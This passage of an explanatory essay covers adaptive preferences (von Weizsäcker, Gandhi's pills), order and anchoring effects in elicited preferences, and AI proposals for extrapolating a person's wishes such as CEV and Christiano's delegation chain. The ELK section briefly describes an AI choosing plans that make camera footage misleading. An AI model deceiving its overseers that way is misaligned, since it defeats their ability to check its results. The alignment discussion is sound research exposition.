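The fixed ranking $V$ in this example ranks by the product $xy$. The sum of two positive numbers is always at least twice the square root of their product, so the sum in her rule can be below 2 only if $x'y'$ is greater than $xy$. Every step she accepts therefore raises $xy$, here from 64 to 78, 90 and 104, so no improvement sequence can bring her back to 64.

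### What if she wants whatever she lacks?

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences "anti-adaptive" if getting used to something makes a person like it less. In the simplest case, with two options, Nora wants the cello when she is used to the office, and the office when she is used to the cello. Two changes, each an improvement by her preferences at the time, return her to where she began.

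She can even end up with less of everything. Suppose we reverse the effect of habit in the last example by setting $\mu = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. Starting from 4 hours of lessons and 16 with friends, she would gladly switch to 13 and 3. Once used to that, she would switch to 3 and 15, which is an hour less of each than she started with.

People whose preferences go in circles may simply like variety. Day's *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* describes a holidaymaker who can afford either the ski slopes or the beach and always prefers whichever they did not visit last. Even with perfect foresight, this person's best plan is to alternate forever. Day thinks people's taste for novelty is so pervasive that economists should reject the idea of a stable long-run ranking.

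Von Weizsäcker replies that we should count consumption over periods long enough to contain the whole cycle. People who alternate between meat and fish still get used to eating a certain amount of meat over a year. This works well for dinners and holidays, but less well if Nora spends ten years in an office, ten as a musician and ten more in an office, because she has few decades to average over.

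Day also describes people who never settle into any pattern. Suppose that having more lessons increases Nora's taste for them until they take half her budget, and beyond that point reduces it. If $s$ is the share of her budget that she spends on lessons in one period, the share in the next period is

$$s' = r\,s(1-s),$$

where $r$ depends on her psychology and grows with the square of her income. For $r$ between 1 and 2 she settles into a habit, but above about 3.57 her spending can fluctuate erratically. With $r = 3.9$, a starting share of 20 percent leads to 16 percent after seven periods, while a starting share of 21 percent leads to 61 percent. Someone who knew the rule but was slightly wrong about her present habits could not predict what she would want.

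### Why are adaptive preferences not enough?

Even a person with adaptive preferences can go in a circle if the options do not meet the other conditions of Theorem 1. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three options, which we can imagine as cities:

| Lives in | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris, Berlin, Rome |
| Paris | Rome, Paris, Berlin |
| Rome | Berlin, Rome, Paris |

Someone with these tastes moves from Berlin to Paris, from Paris to Rome, and from Rome back to Berlin. After each move they still prefer the new city to the one they just left, so every pair of cities satisfies the definition of adaptive preferences.

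The definition only guarantees that the person will not want to undo their last move. They can still return to Berlin by making further moves. If the options were divisible goods, the no-detour condition would require some mixture of Berlin and Rome that could replace Paris as the middle step, but no such city exists. The short proof also fails, because it would require a person who is used to Berlin to enjoy it more than they actually do.

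The abstract of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) states that improvement sequences are free of circles "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. The example of the three cities shows that this claim needs further conditions. Those conditions are reasonable for food and music lessons, but not for becoming a parent, which Nora cannot do partially. In her largest decisions, she could approve of every step after taking it and still end up where she started.

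### What does a long-run ranking measure?

Von Weizsäcker first proved a version of these results for two goods only, in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971). Two goods are a special case for much the same reason as in Volterra's criticism of Pareto.

Other economists were asking when a long-run utility function exists, meaning one that fits what a person buys once their habits have settled. According to Day, W. M. Gorman showed in 1967 that its existence requires stringent conditions, and Robert Pollak and A. El-Safty sharpened the result in 1976. That same year Peter Hammond, in a very general treatment, linked stable long-run choices to the absence of circles. At constant prices and income, Hammond's consumer never goes back to an option they have already rejected.

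*Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (Pollak, 1976) gives a counterexample to von Weizsäcker's conjecture about when a long-run utility function exists. For the linear habits Pollak studied, one exists only if the person's settled purchases could have come from an additive utility function, in which the value of one good does not depend on the amount of another. Nora's preferences are not additive, because her practice room and cello lessons are each worthless without the other.

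Pollak's result is compatible with Theorem 2, which assumes that there are no circular improvement sequences. If no utility function fits a person's settled purchases and the theorem's other conditions hold, the person must have such a sequence. Von Weizsäcker recalled in 2005 that many theorists had doubted his early result would extend beyond two goods, so nobody had developed it into a theory of welfare. He later restated both theorems in his book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), where he argues that the experimental evidence against fixed preferences is consistent with adaptive ones.

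Even when a long-run ranking exists, it may not measure welfare, as in Nora's case. $V$ ranks 13 hours of lessons and 8 with friends above her original 4 and 16. She disagrees with that ranking at the start, and by the end she agrees with it because of tastes she acquired along the way. Strictly, $V$ records only where a series of acceptable offers could take her.

Von Weizsäcker uses the Improvement Axiom to get from "reachable" to "better". Under this axiom, people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change, as long as they expect improvements will not lead them back to the start. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is the only place where his theory compares one set of tastes with another.

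In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), Christoph Vanberg finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. Both may be improvement sequences, so the theory alone provides no way to distinguish them. Day makes a similar point about potential addicts, who must prefer abstinence to anything they might later want, even though a series of apparent improvements would lead them into addiction.

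Vanberg's larger worry is coercion. If $V$ shows what is truly better for Nora, she is wrong to refuse the direct jump to 13 hours of lessons, and someone could justify forcing her to make it, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. In von Weizsäcker's own historical example, the kings of Prussia went to great trouble to persuade or force their subjects to eat potatoes, which the subjects later preferred to other staple foods.

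Vanberg draws on Viktor Vanberg's 2005 distinction between "utility individualism" and "choice individualism." In utility individualism, the test of a policy is how well it serves people's true interests, which requires a ranking such as $V$. Choice individualism requires only that people choose for themselves, so it needs no such ranking, whether or not preferences are adaptive. Von Weizsäcker defines liberty in terms of people's own choices, which suggests choice individualism.

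On that view, an adviser could use $V$ to learn which lives Nora might reach by her own choices, but not to justify skipping the steps. The adviser would still have a lot of power. An adviser who knew how her tastes adapt could lead her to 13 hours of lessons without force, just by making the three smaller offers in the right order.

### When the end depends on the beginning

Theorem 2 assumes that a person with a given budget always settles on the same bundle. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that this may be false. Two people with the same budget might settle on different bundles because they started with different tastes or encountered the options in a different order. The second case would be an order effect caused by experience rather than by the order of questions in a survey.

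With only two goods, he can still construct the ranking $V$, which may place one of these end points above the other. But the person at the lower one has no reason to move, because every small change they can afford looks worse. An improvement sequence leads to the higher end point, but its middle stages cost more than their budget. They could borrow to get through those stages and repay the loan at the end, if they knew the sequence existed.

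Von Weizsäcker suspects that many people and countries are stuck this way. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care, and he guesses that two of the three could do better. Smokers may be stuck too, and may need outside help because quitting takes more willpower than they have. He would consider advertising illegitimate if it kept customers at a worse end point that they would otherwise have left.

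But all these judgements about which end point is worse rely on $V$, which may not measure welfare. If the British came to prefer the Swiss system after years of using it, that might show that it was better, or only that they had got used to it.

### Gandhi and the pills

A sequence of improvements can also end somewhere terrible without going in a circle. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. With 99 percent of his reluctance left, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

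Suppose that every version of Gandhi would accept becoming at most 5 percentage points less reluctant to kill than he is now. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills, which would leave him at 95 percent. But the 95 percent Gandhi then decides whether to take a sixth, and he would be comfortable at 90 percent. The 90 percent Gandhi would be comfortable at 85, and so on, until he has taken enough pills to go on a killing rampage.

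Quinn's self-torturer also accepted a long series of small steps for money, but at the end he would have paid everything to undo them. The final Gandhi would not undo any of his. His preferences are adaptive, since each pill makes him mind the previous one less, but they are not circular. Every choice he makes fits a ranking in which more pills are better, and that ranking places a murderer with $100 million above a pacifist with nothing. This is a clear case of drift, because only the original Gandhi objects to the outcome.

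Alexander's solution is to set a limit in advance. The original Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He then keeps 95 percent of his reluctance and has $5 million for charity. After five pills, he would like to move the limit to 90 percent, so the original limit has to bind him even if he no longer agrees with it.

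Alexander calls such a limit a "Schelling fence", after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can converge on choices that stand out. Its exact position can be arbitrary, but it helps if it is conspicuous. When Alexander plays a computer game late at night, midnight works better as a stopping time than 12:10, because with any later time he would be tempted to add another ten minutes.

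The fence also has to depend on something that the steps do not change. The pills weaken Gandhi's reluctance to murder but not his honesty or his attachment to his possessions, so an oath or a threat to those possessions can keep him from crossing the fence. If each pill also made him care less about keeping promises, the oath would weaken along with his pacifism.

Foresight could sometimes have the same effect. Suppose there are exactly 100 pills, each removes 1 percentage point of the original reluctance, and every Gandhi predicts his successors perfectly. A Gandhi at 5 percent or below will take all the remaining pills, because 0 is within his tolerance. The Gandhi at 6 percent will stop, because he knows that one more pill would lead to 0, which is too far for him. By the same reasoning, others will stop at 12, 18 and so on up to 96. The original Gandhi can therefore safely take four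 pills, because he knows that the Gandhi at 96 percent will refuse the fifth.

But this protection requires much more knowledge than an oath does, because it depends on details at the end of the series. If the pills could not reduce his reluctance below 2 percent, the highest stopping point would be 98 instead of 96. The protection also fails if a later Gandhi does not look ahead, or if nobody knows how many pills there are.

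### What does a fixed limit cost?

Alexander's example makes limits look good because almost everyone wants Gandhi to remain a pacifist. But a man who grew up hating a neighbouring people might become a little less hostile with every conversation he has with them. If he swore at the start never to lose more than 5 percent of his hostility, the oath would preserve his prejudice as well as Gandhi's oath preserves his pacifism.

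Nora's case is less clear. At the start she would refuse to cut her time with friends from 16 hours to 8, so she might promise herself never to go below 12. She would then stop at 6 hours of lessons and 13 with friends. The promise prevents a change she rejects, but it also prevents her from finding out what serious playing is like. She also made it before she had the taste she needed to judge.

If she lets herself revise the limit when she reaches it, the person revising it will already have changed, which is how the 95 percent Gandhi gets to 90. She could instead let someone else decide, or pick a later version of herself whom she trusts, as in proposals for a chain of trusted successors. A friend who had taken no pills would certainly stop Gandhi from taking the sixth, but a friend who had never played an instrument might also stop Nora from taking a seventh hour of lessons.

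## How much do order and earlier answers change what people say they want?

Months of practice can change what Nora enjoys, and answering questions about practice might change it too, or at least what she says next. A long list of comparisons records her wishes accurately only if her later answers don't depend on her earlier ones. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's answers depend on earlier ones by varying the first question, the order of the questions, and what people believe they answered.

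### Can a random number set a price?

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random draw could make either answer binding. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

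Psychologists call the pull of an irrelevant number anchoring. Ariely and colleagues call the pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the starting level is arbitrary but people adjust sensibly from it. They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices for an item. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Her tastes don't determine whether she buys the ordinary bottle at $25. But once she agrees to buy it, she has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent. Anyone who saw only her prices would think they came from settled tastes.

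The students might have taken the number as a hint about market value. In later experiments, people therefore priced an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price and which they had already heard. Ninety students used three digits of their social security numbers as the anchor, then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of three lengths. Those with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with lower numbers for $3.55. The order of the questions mattered as well:

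| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups charged about the same for an extra 500 seconds ($3.37 and $3.15), but students who began with the shortest sound charged nearly $2 more for every sound. The two groups' first prices were fairly close, although one group was pricing six times as much noise as the other. From there, one group raised its prices and the other lowered them. Neither column contains a cycle, so both would pass a test for consistency.

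In another experiment, 44 students priced three equally unpleasant noises, each after a question that mentioned a different sum. One group saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three sums, but the first sum had more effect than the most recent one: the group that began at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and the group that began at 90 asked for 63.

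The influence seemed limited, since the anchors made no difference when the ninety students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. But anchors also affected choices that didn't involve money. At Berkeley, 59 people first said whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or hear the noise. The question specified one minute of noise for half of them and three minutes for the other half. When they later chose between drinks of many sizes and noises of many lengths, the one-minute group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink, and the three-minute group would put up with 162.

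In these experiments, people reliably said that more noise was worse, but an irrelevant number affected how much noise they would trade for something else. Someone building a long-term goal for Nora needs to know trade-offs like this, such as how much salary an evening of music is worth to her. If her first answer sets that rate by accident, her later answers may all be consistent with it.

### Do the anchoring results replicate?

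Later experiments also find anchoring, but the effects are usually smaller. We can compare experiments by dividing the average price offered by people with anchor numbers in the top fifth by the average for those in the bottom fifth. In the original experiment, this ratio was between 2.2 and 3.5 for four of the products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried similar products with 78 students and got ratios slightly below 1, which means no effect in the expected direction. They found no anchoring for lotteries either.

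Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, looked for the cause of the disagreement. They tested 116 students, some in class and some in a laboratory, using either social security numbers or numbers drawn from a deck of cards. Neither the setting nor the source of the numbers mattered. The ratios for comparable products were between 1.3 and 1.8, and each extra dollar in the random number raised the average price by 19 cents. A further experiment with 82 students found a similar increase of 23 cents.

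Another team repeated one of the noise experiments and reported a failure to replicate. Prices given after the high and low anchors differed by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the new result was too imprecise to count as a failure, since it was compatible with an effect as large as 0.64. Nearly half the prices in the replication were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them.

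*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average anchoring effect at 0.83 standard deviations across all kinds of judgement. It also finds evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. Ariely and colleagues' experiment with the keyboard and wine met both conditions, so the modest effects Yoon and colleagues found when they repeated it are probably a better guide than the original ones.

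An anchor's influence can also outlast the session. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) ran experiments on what people would pay and found that the anchor's effect weakened over time but did not disappear.

### What if someone changes the answer?

People's later choices can be influenced by an earlier answer they only believe they gave. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had picked. People often failed to notice and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues had people choose again and found that they were more likely to pick a face if they had been misled into thinking they picked it the first time. Another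 team that year found a similar shift in preferences for faces, but it had disappeared a week later.

Changes in political opinions lasted longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at Lund University to rate their agreement with 12 statements about current Swedish policy from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The software had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted 52 percent of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

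When people had accepted an altered answer, their own rating moved about 24 points towards it within minutes, and about 13 points of the shift remained after a week. By then, 41 percent of these ratings were still on the opposite side from the person's original view, compared with 12 percent of unaltered ratings. A second experiment with 232 people gave similar results (47 and 17 percent).

These figures probably exaggerate the effect on a typical opinion, because people were more likely to accept an alteration when they had felt unsure of their original answer. A fairer comparison also includes the alterations that people corrected. The average shift, relative to untouched answers, was then about 13 points within minutes and 5 points after a week in the first experiment, and about 12 and 7 points in the second.

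Half the participants also had to explain their answers aloud. When they accepted an altered answer, their ratings moved about 10 points further than those of people who had only read the answer out. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) ran studies close to real elections and also concluded that inventing reasons plays an important part in changing attitudes. Explaining a genuine answer had no such effect in the 2018 experiments. An assistant could therefore probably ask Nora for her reasons without much harm, as long as it had recorded her answer correctly. If it wrongly told her that she preferred office weeks and then asked why, she might begin to prefer them.

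### Are experts immune to order?

Philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they consider dilemmas, even though they think about consistency for a living. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia to judge pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley either by switching it onto a track where it will kill someone else, or by pushing someone into its path. People judge the switch more harshly if they have just considered the push. The effects of order were about as large among philosophers as in the other two groups.

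An order effect need not be a mistake, because the first case may teach someone something that bears on the second. But after judging all the cases, when everyone had read the same material, the philosophers also said whether they accepted general principles, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the cases still substantially affected which principles they endorsed.

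In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects. Familiarity with the trolley problem and expertise on the specific issues did not reduce them either, and philosophers who said they had already held a stable opinion were just as susceptible as the rest.

This weakens the hope that reflection will remove order effects from a chain. But people had only a short pause to reflect, not years, and these dilemmas are hard partly because people feel pulled both ways.

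### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Jack Brehm introduced a design in 1956 in which people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. People usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that the same pattern would appear even if preferences never changed. Suppose Nora rates two records at 6 each, but her ratings are noisy and she really likes one at 7 and the other at 5. She will probably choose the one she likes more. When she rates them again, the most likely scores are 7 and 5. Her choice then appears to have moved the records 2 points apart, when it only reflected a difference that already existed but didn't show in her first ratings.

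Chen and Risen showed the problem by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings of the items they later chose had already risen between the first and second rating. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of choosing by subtracting this group's change from the change in people who choose between the two ratings. In 2021, Michal Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that dealt with this problem and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

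Tali Sharot and colleagues tested whether choosing something makes people like it more, using choices that could not reflect their existing tastes. They told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had actually shown nonsense. People rated a destination higher after believing they had chosen it, but not when a computer had chosen for them. In a follow-up, the effect was still present two to three years later.

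People had liked these destinations about equally, which may be why so little was enough to separate them. Kanwal and Tran review this research in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) and conclude that choices most often change preferences that were weak or uncertain to begin with.

Noise can also make preferences look less stable than they are. For example, people might choose the safer of two gambles but name a higher price for the riskier one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out how far choices and prices could disagree if people's preferences were stable but their answers contained errors. Across two collections of experiments, 80 to 90 percent were consistent with stable preferences. This is reassuring about averages, but individuals' choices often looked inconsistent with stable preferences once the analysis took account of the prices they had named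 themselves.

### Do people foresee how they will change?

If Nora could predict how her tastes would change, she could allow for it when she answered. *The End of History Illusion*, a 2013 paper by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, examined such predictions among more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants predicted how much their personality, values or favourite things would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. People of a given age typically predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

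The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this, the researchers used a survey that had measured Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that the error was in the predictions.

A statistical objection is harder to answer. For personality and values, participants filled in a questionnaire as they expected to answer it in ten years. Suppose Nora knows that her score is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 point. Her best single guess is her present score, so she appears to predict no change even though she knows her score will change. Ten years later, she would correctly report a change of 1 point, and the study would count the difference as an illusion even though she had made no mistake. The concert prices avoid this problem, but old favourites may be cheap for other reasons, such as the band being past its best.

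Projection bias is a more specific error, in which people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones too closely. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described it in 2003 with the formula

$$\tilde{u}(c, s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s') + \alpha\,u(c, s).$$

Here $s$ is the person's present state, $s'$ is the future one, and $\tilde{u}$ is how much the person expects to enjoy $c$ in the future state. The person predicts perfectly when $\alpha = 0$ and expects no change in taste when $\alpha = 1$. If Nora values a month of serious playing at 2 today, she might value it at 10 once she was used to it. With $\alpha = 0.4$ she will expect to value it at 6.8, so she correctly predicts that she would value it more but underestimates how much.

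In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered office workers in Amsterdam a choice of snacks for a particular time the following week. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

| | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Would be hungry when the snack came | 78 | 56 |
| Would not be hungry when the snack came | 42 | 26 |

People allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also influenced them. If the matched cases, 78 and 26, show what people really want in each state, the other two imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The bias also appears outside experiments. In 2007, Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found that catalogue customers were about 4 percent more likely to return cold-weather items if it had been 30°F colder on the day they ordered.

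Hunger and cold weather pass quickly, and most people have plenty of practice predicting them. Nora has never been forty or spent ten years as a musician, so her $\alpha$ for those changes could well be higher, but these experiments do not measure it.

### Which shifts could steer a long chain?

Suppose each Sunday's questions push Nora 1 point towards office work. If half of the accumulated effect fades every week, it can never exceed 2 points. But if a tenth of each push is permanent, the permanent parts alone add up to 78 points after her 780 Sundays, just as a small constant bias added up in her chain of judgements. Therefore, a small influence that lasts and always points the same way matters far more than a large one that fades.

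A follow-up after one week cannot show how much of a shift is permanent. The 13 points that remained in Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment might last for years or fade to zero. Sharot and colleagues' holiday ratings are the best evidence for lasting change, but they show the effect of only one small influence, on options that people already liked about equally. Researchers have not shown that many such shifts add up over years.

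Temporary shifts can still do damage in two situations. If Nora answers all her cards in one afternoon, an influence that would be gone by next week can affect her answers to the remaining cards. She may also act on an answer before the influence wears off, for example by signing a two-year contract with the firm. Asking her again some weeks later, in a different order, would reveal many of these shifts, but not which set of answers to believe.

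Many opinions are much steadier than these experiments might suggest. Strandberg and colleagues' participants moved only about 2 points in a week on questions where nobody had altered their answers. The same paper cites a study that followed people for almost four decades, in which their party loyalties stayed the same and only a minority of their other political attitudes fluctuated. Kanwal and Tran report that people's broad values also tend to persist, although personality and priorities shift with age. Almost all of Ariely and colleagues' students agreed about which of two similar products was better, whatever number they had started from.

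Nora's preferences are likely to be harder to influence when she has strong views or is comparing similar things than when she has to trade off very different things she has rarely compared. For example, she can probably predict how she will vote in ten years more reliably than she can say how much salary she would give up for a year of music.

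## How would an AI extrapolate a person's wishes through a chain of local judgements?

An AI system that acted on whatever Nora said today would also act on her anchors, her passing moods and her gaps in knowledge. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for ways to have a system act on a person's extrapolated volition instead. Yudkowsky (2004) described the best-known target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starting from a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

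Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to everyone. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly. It presents CEV as a target only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

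More knowledge is not always enough to extrapolate a person's wishes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because that volition also includes Fred's wish to be a better person.

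Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how badly an extrapolation can go wrong:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. Nora's is large if small accidents decide whether she ends up wanting a partner's life or a musician's.
- **Muddle** is how far the person contradicts themselves. Someone who would not want a banana if they had one, but would complain if they didn't, is muddled about bananas.
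- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

He wanted these measures to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

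None of this explains how the AI would extrapolate. Yudkowsky wrote that it would do "something complicated", and he called his essay obsolete two days after writing it. But his definition of distance suggests a chain of steps, because distance depends partly on whether the extrapolation proceeded by firm steps.

### Defining a goal by what someone would conclude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean describing a process that would produce a goal, instead of writing down the goal itself. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, tried to describe such a process precisely enough to put into code.

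To apply his method to Nora, we would scan her brain and define a mathematical model of her from the data. We would also define an imaginary computer with unlimited power for the model to use. The modelled Nora could make herself comfortable, create colleagues and think for as long as she liked, then give her verdict as a number. The AI's goal would be to make that number as high as possible. It would reason about the likely result without ever running the whole calculation, much as a mathematician can prove things about a sum too long to write out.

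Christiano thought this was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

An online discussion from the same year, *formalizing value extrapolation*, raised several objections. The imaginary Nora has to build her surroundings from nothing, so her first choices could have chaotic effects on everything she later decides. She would also have to prevent drift in herself and in any colleagues she created. Christiano added that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, which might change her views about how much hypothetical people matter.

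One commenter argued that an exact definition could still be useless to the AI. Suppose we replaced Nora's brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly work back from, and an instruction to search every possible set of data for the one that matches. The definition would still pick out Nora, but an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing about her from it, not even that she dislikes torture. Raw brain data might be almost as hard for an early AI to interpret. The reply was that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them, but it would need to understand people fairly well before it could do either.

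In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considered a smaller change. The original idea gives each possible world $w$ a value $U(w)$, which is how good the person would judge $w$ to be after ideal reflection. He suggested defining a value $U'(a)$ for each action $a$ in the same way. Judging a whole world might take so much thought that Nora would have to become a very different person, whereas actions are "close to home". She would still need to understand an action's consequences, but only as well as the AI does.

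Christiano later gave two reasons for redesigning the proposal more thoroughly. First, an AI able to gain power in the real world might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. Second, the people in the definition would live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions. He wanted a definition that depended only on predictions that a capable AI could easily make about people living ordinary lives.

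### The delegation chain

That redesign appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which is mainly about training an AI to report truthfully what it knows. An AI that chooses plans by how good the results will look on camera may choose one that makes the footage misleading, so Christiano and colleagues want it to tell people what it knows about events off camera. They also describe how its answers could define a long-term goal, to show why truthful reporting would be useful even if the AI could answer only questions about things people already understand.

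For Nora, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The AI considers many actions and predicts the world each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain people to whom Nora could hand over her judgement, such as different versions of herself tomorrow.
2. Nora asks the AI what happens to these people over the next 24 hours, and picks the one whose decisions she trusts most. If one version of her has missed a meal and another has eaten, she will probably prefer the second. She doesn't try to work out the long-run consequences. Call the person she picks $H_1$.
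3. $H_1$ picks a successor, $H_2$, in the same way. Since $H_1$ doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict this choice.
4. The process continues through $H_3$, $H_4$ and so on for a long time. The delegates learn and grow, and gradually form opinions about distant outcomes that Nora can't judge today.
5. The AI chooses what to do now by predicting how much the last delegate, $H_{\text{limit}}$, would like each action.

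Nora doesn't have to pick herself as her delegate. She could choose someone wiser, or someone else if she were about to die, though Christiano and colleagues expect that most people would usually want to think longer first. They also say that in a realistic version, each delegate would help both to choose delegates and to judge the world.

Nora can't judge the continuation value of a step that might shape her life at forty. In the chain, she relies on her trust in tomorrow's Nora instead, so she only has to decide whether tomorrow's Nora will be in a good position to judge what comes next.

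The AI doesn't need a detailed picture of the last delegate either. Christiano and colleagues think it mostly has to keep people safe, gain influence they can use in many ways, and wait for them to decide what they want. Suppose the firm offers Nora a two-year contract. The AI may not know whether the last delegate will favour accounting or music, but almost any delegate would be glad that she still had her health, her savings, her friends and her cello. A reply on ARC's behalf in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* argues more generally that AI should give people time and safety to work out their values, and that proposals to replace that process have all seemed really bad.

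Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions:

- An AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gains influence and keeps options open.
- People are content for AI systems to do "the basics", by present moral standards, until future people work out what is good.
- The AI can reason about what people want at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do in describing the proposal.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

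Christiano and colleagues also list three complications. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate chooses a range of possible successors with different probabilities, and somebody has to decide how to combine those successors' opinions. A delegate may find that the AI made a bad choice earlier, such as leaving them with no way to get food, and the AI needs to take that into account now. Finally, the AI must answer questions with several conditions, such as what Nora would say next week if it did one thing today and another on Wednesday. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether we can ask this of an AI, but note that any system that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

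### What happens to small errors?

If each delegate makes a small mistake in choosing the next, the chain could lead to a terrible outcome. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already face it in ordinary life. People's daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow, and they hope to reach good conclusions through the same "bucket brigade". They can also be as cautious with the AI as they would be without it.

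Small losses could build up quickly. Suppose, to invent a number, that each thing important to Nora has a 0.1 percent chance of dropping out of what her successor cares about at each daily handover. After $n$ days, the expected share of her values still intact is $0.999^n$.

Now suppose that her delegates can also recover lost values, each with a 1 percent chance per day. If $s$ is the share intact today, the share tomorrow is

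$$s' = 0.999\,s + 0.01\,(1-s).$$

The share stops changing when daily losses equal daily recoveries, so that $0.001\,s = 0.01\,(1-s)$. This gives $s = 0.01/0.011$, or about 91 percent.

| Time | Share intact without recovery | Share intact with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% | 91% |
| 5 years | 16% | 91% |
| 10 years | 2.6% | 91% |

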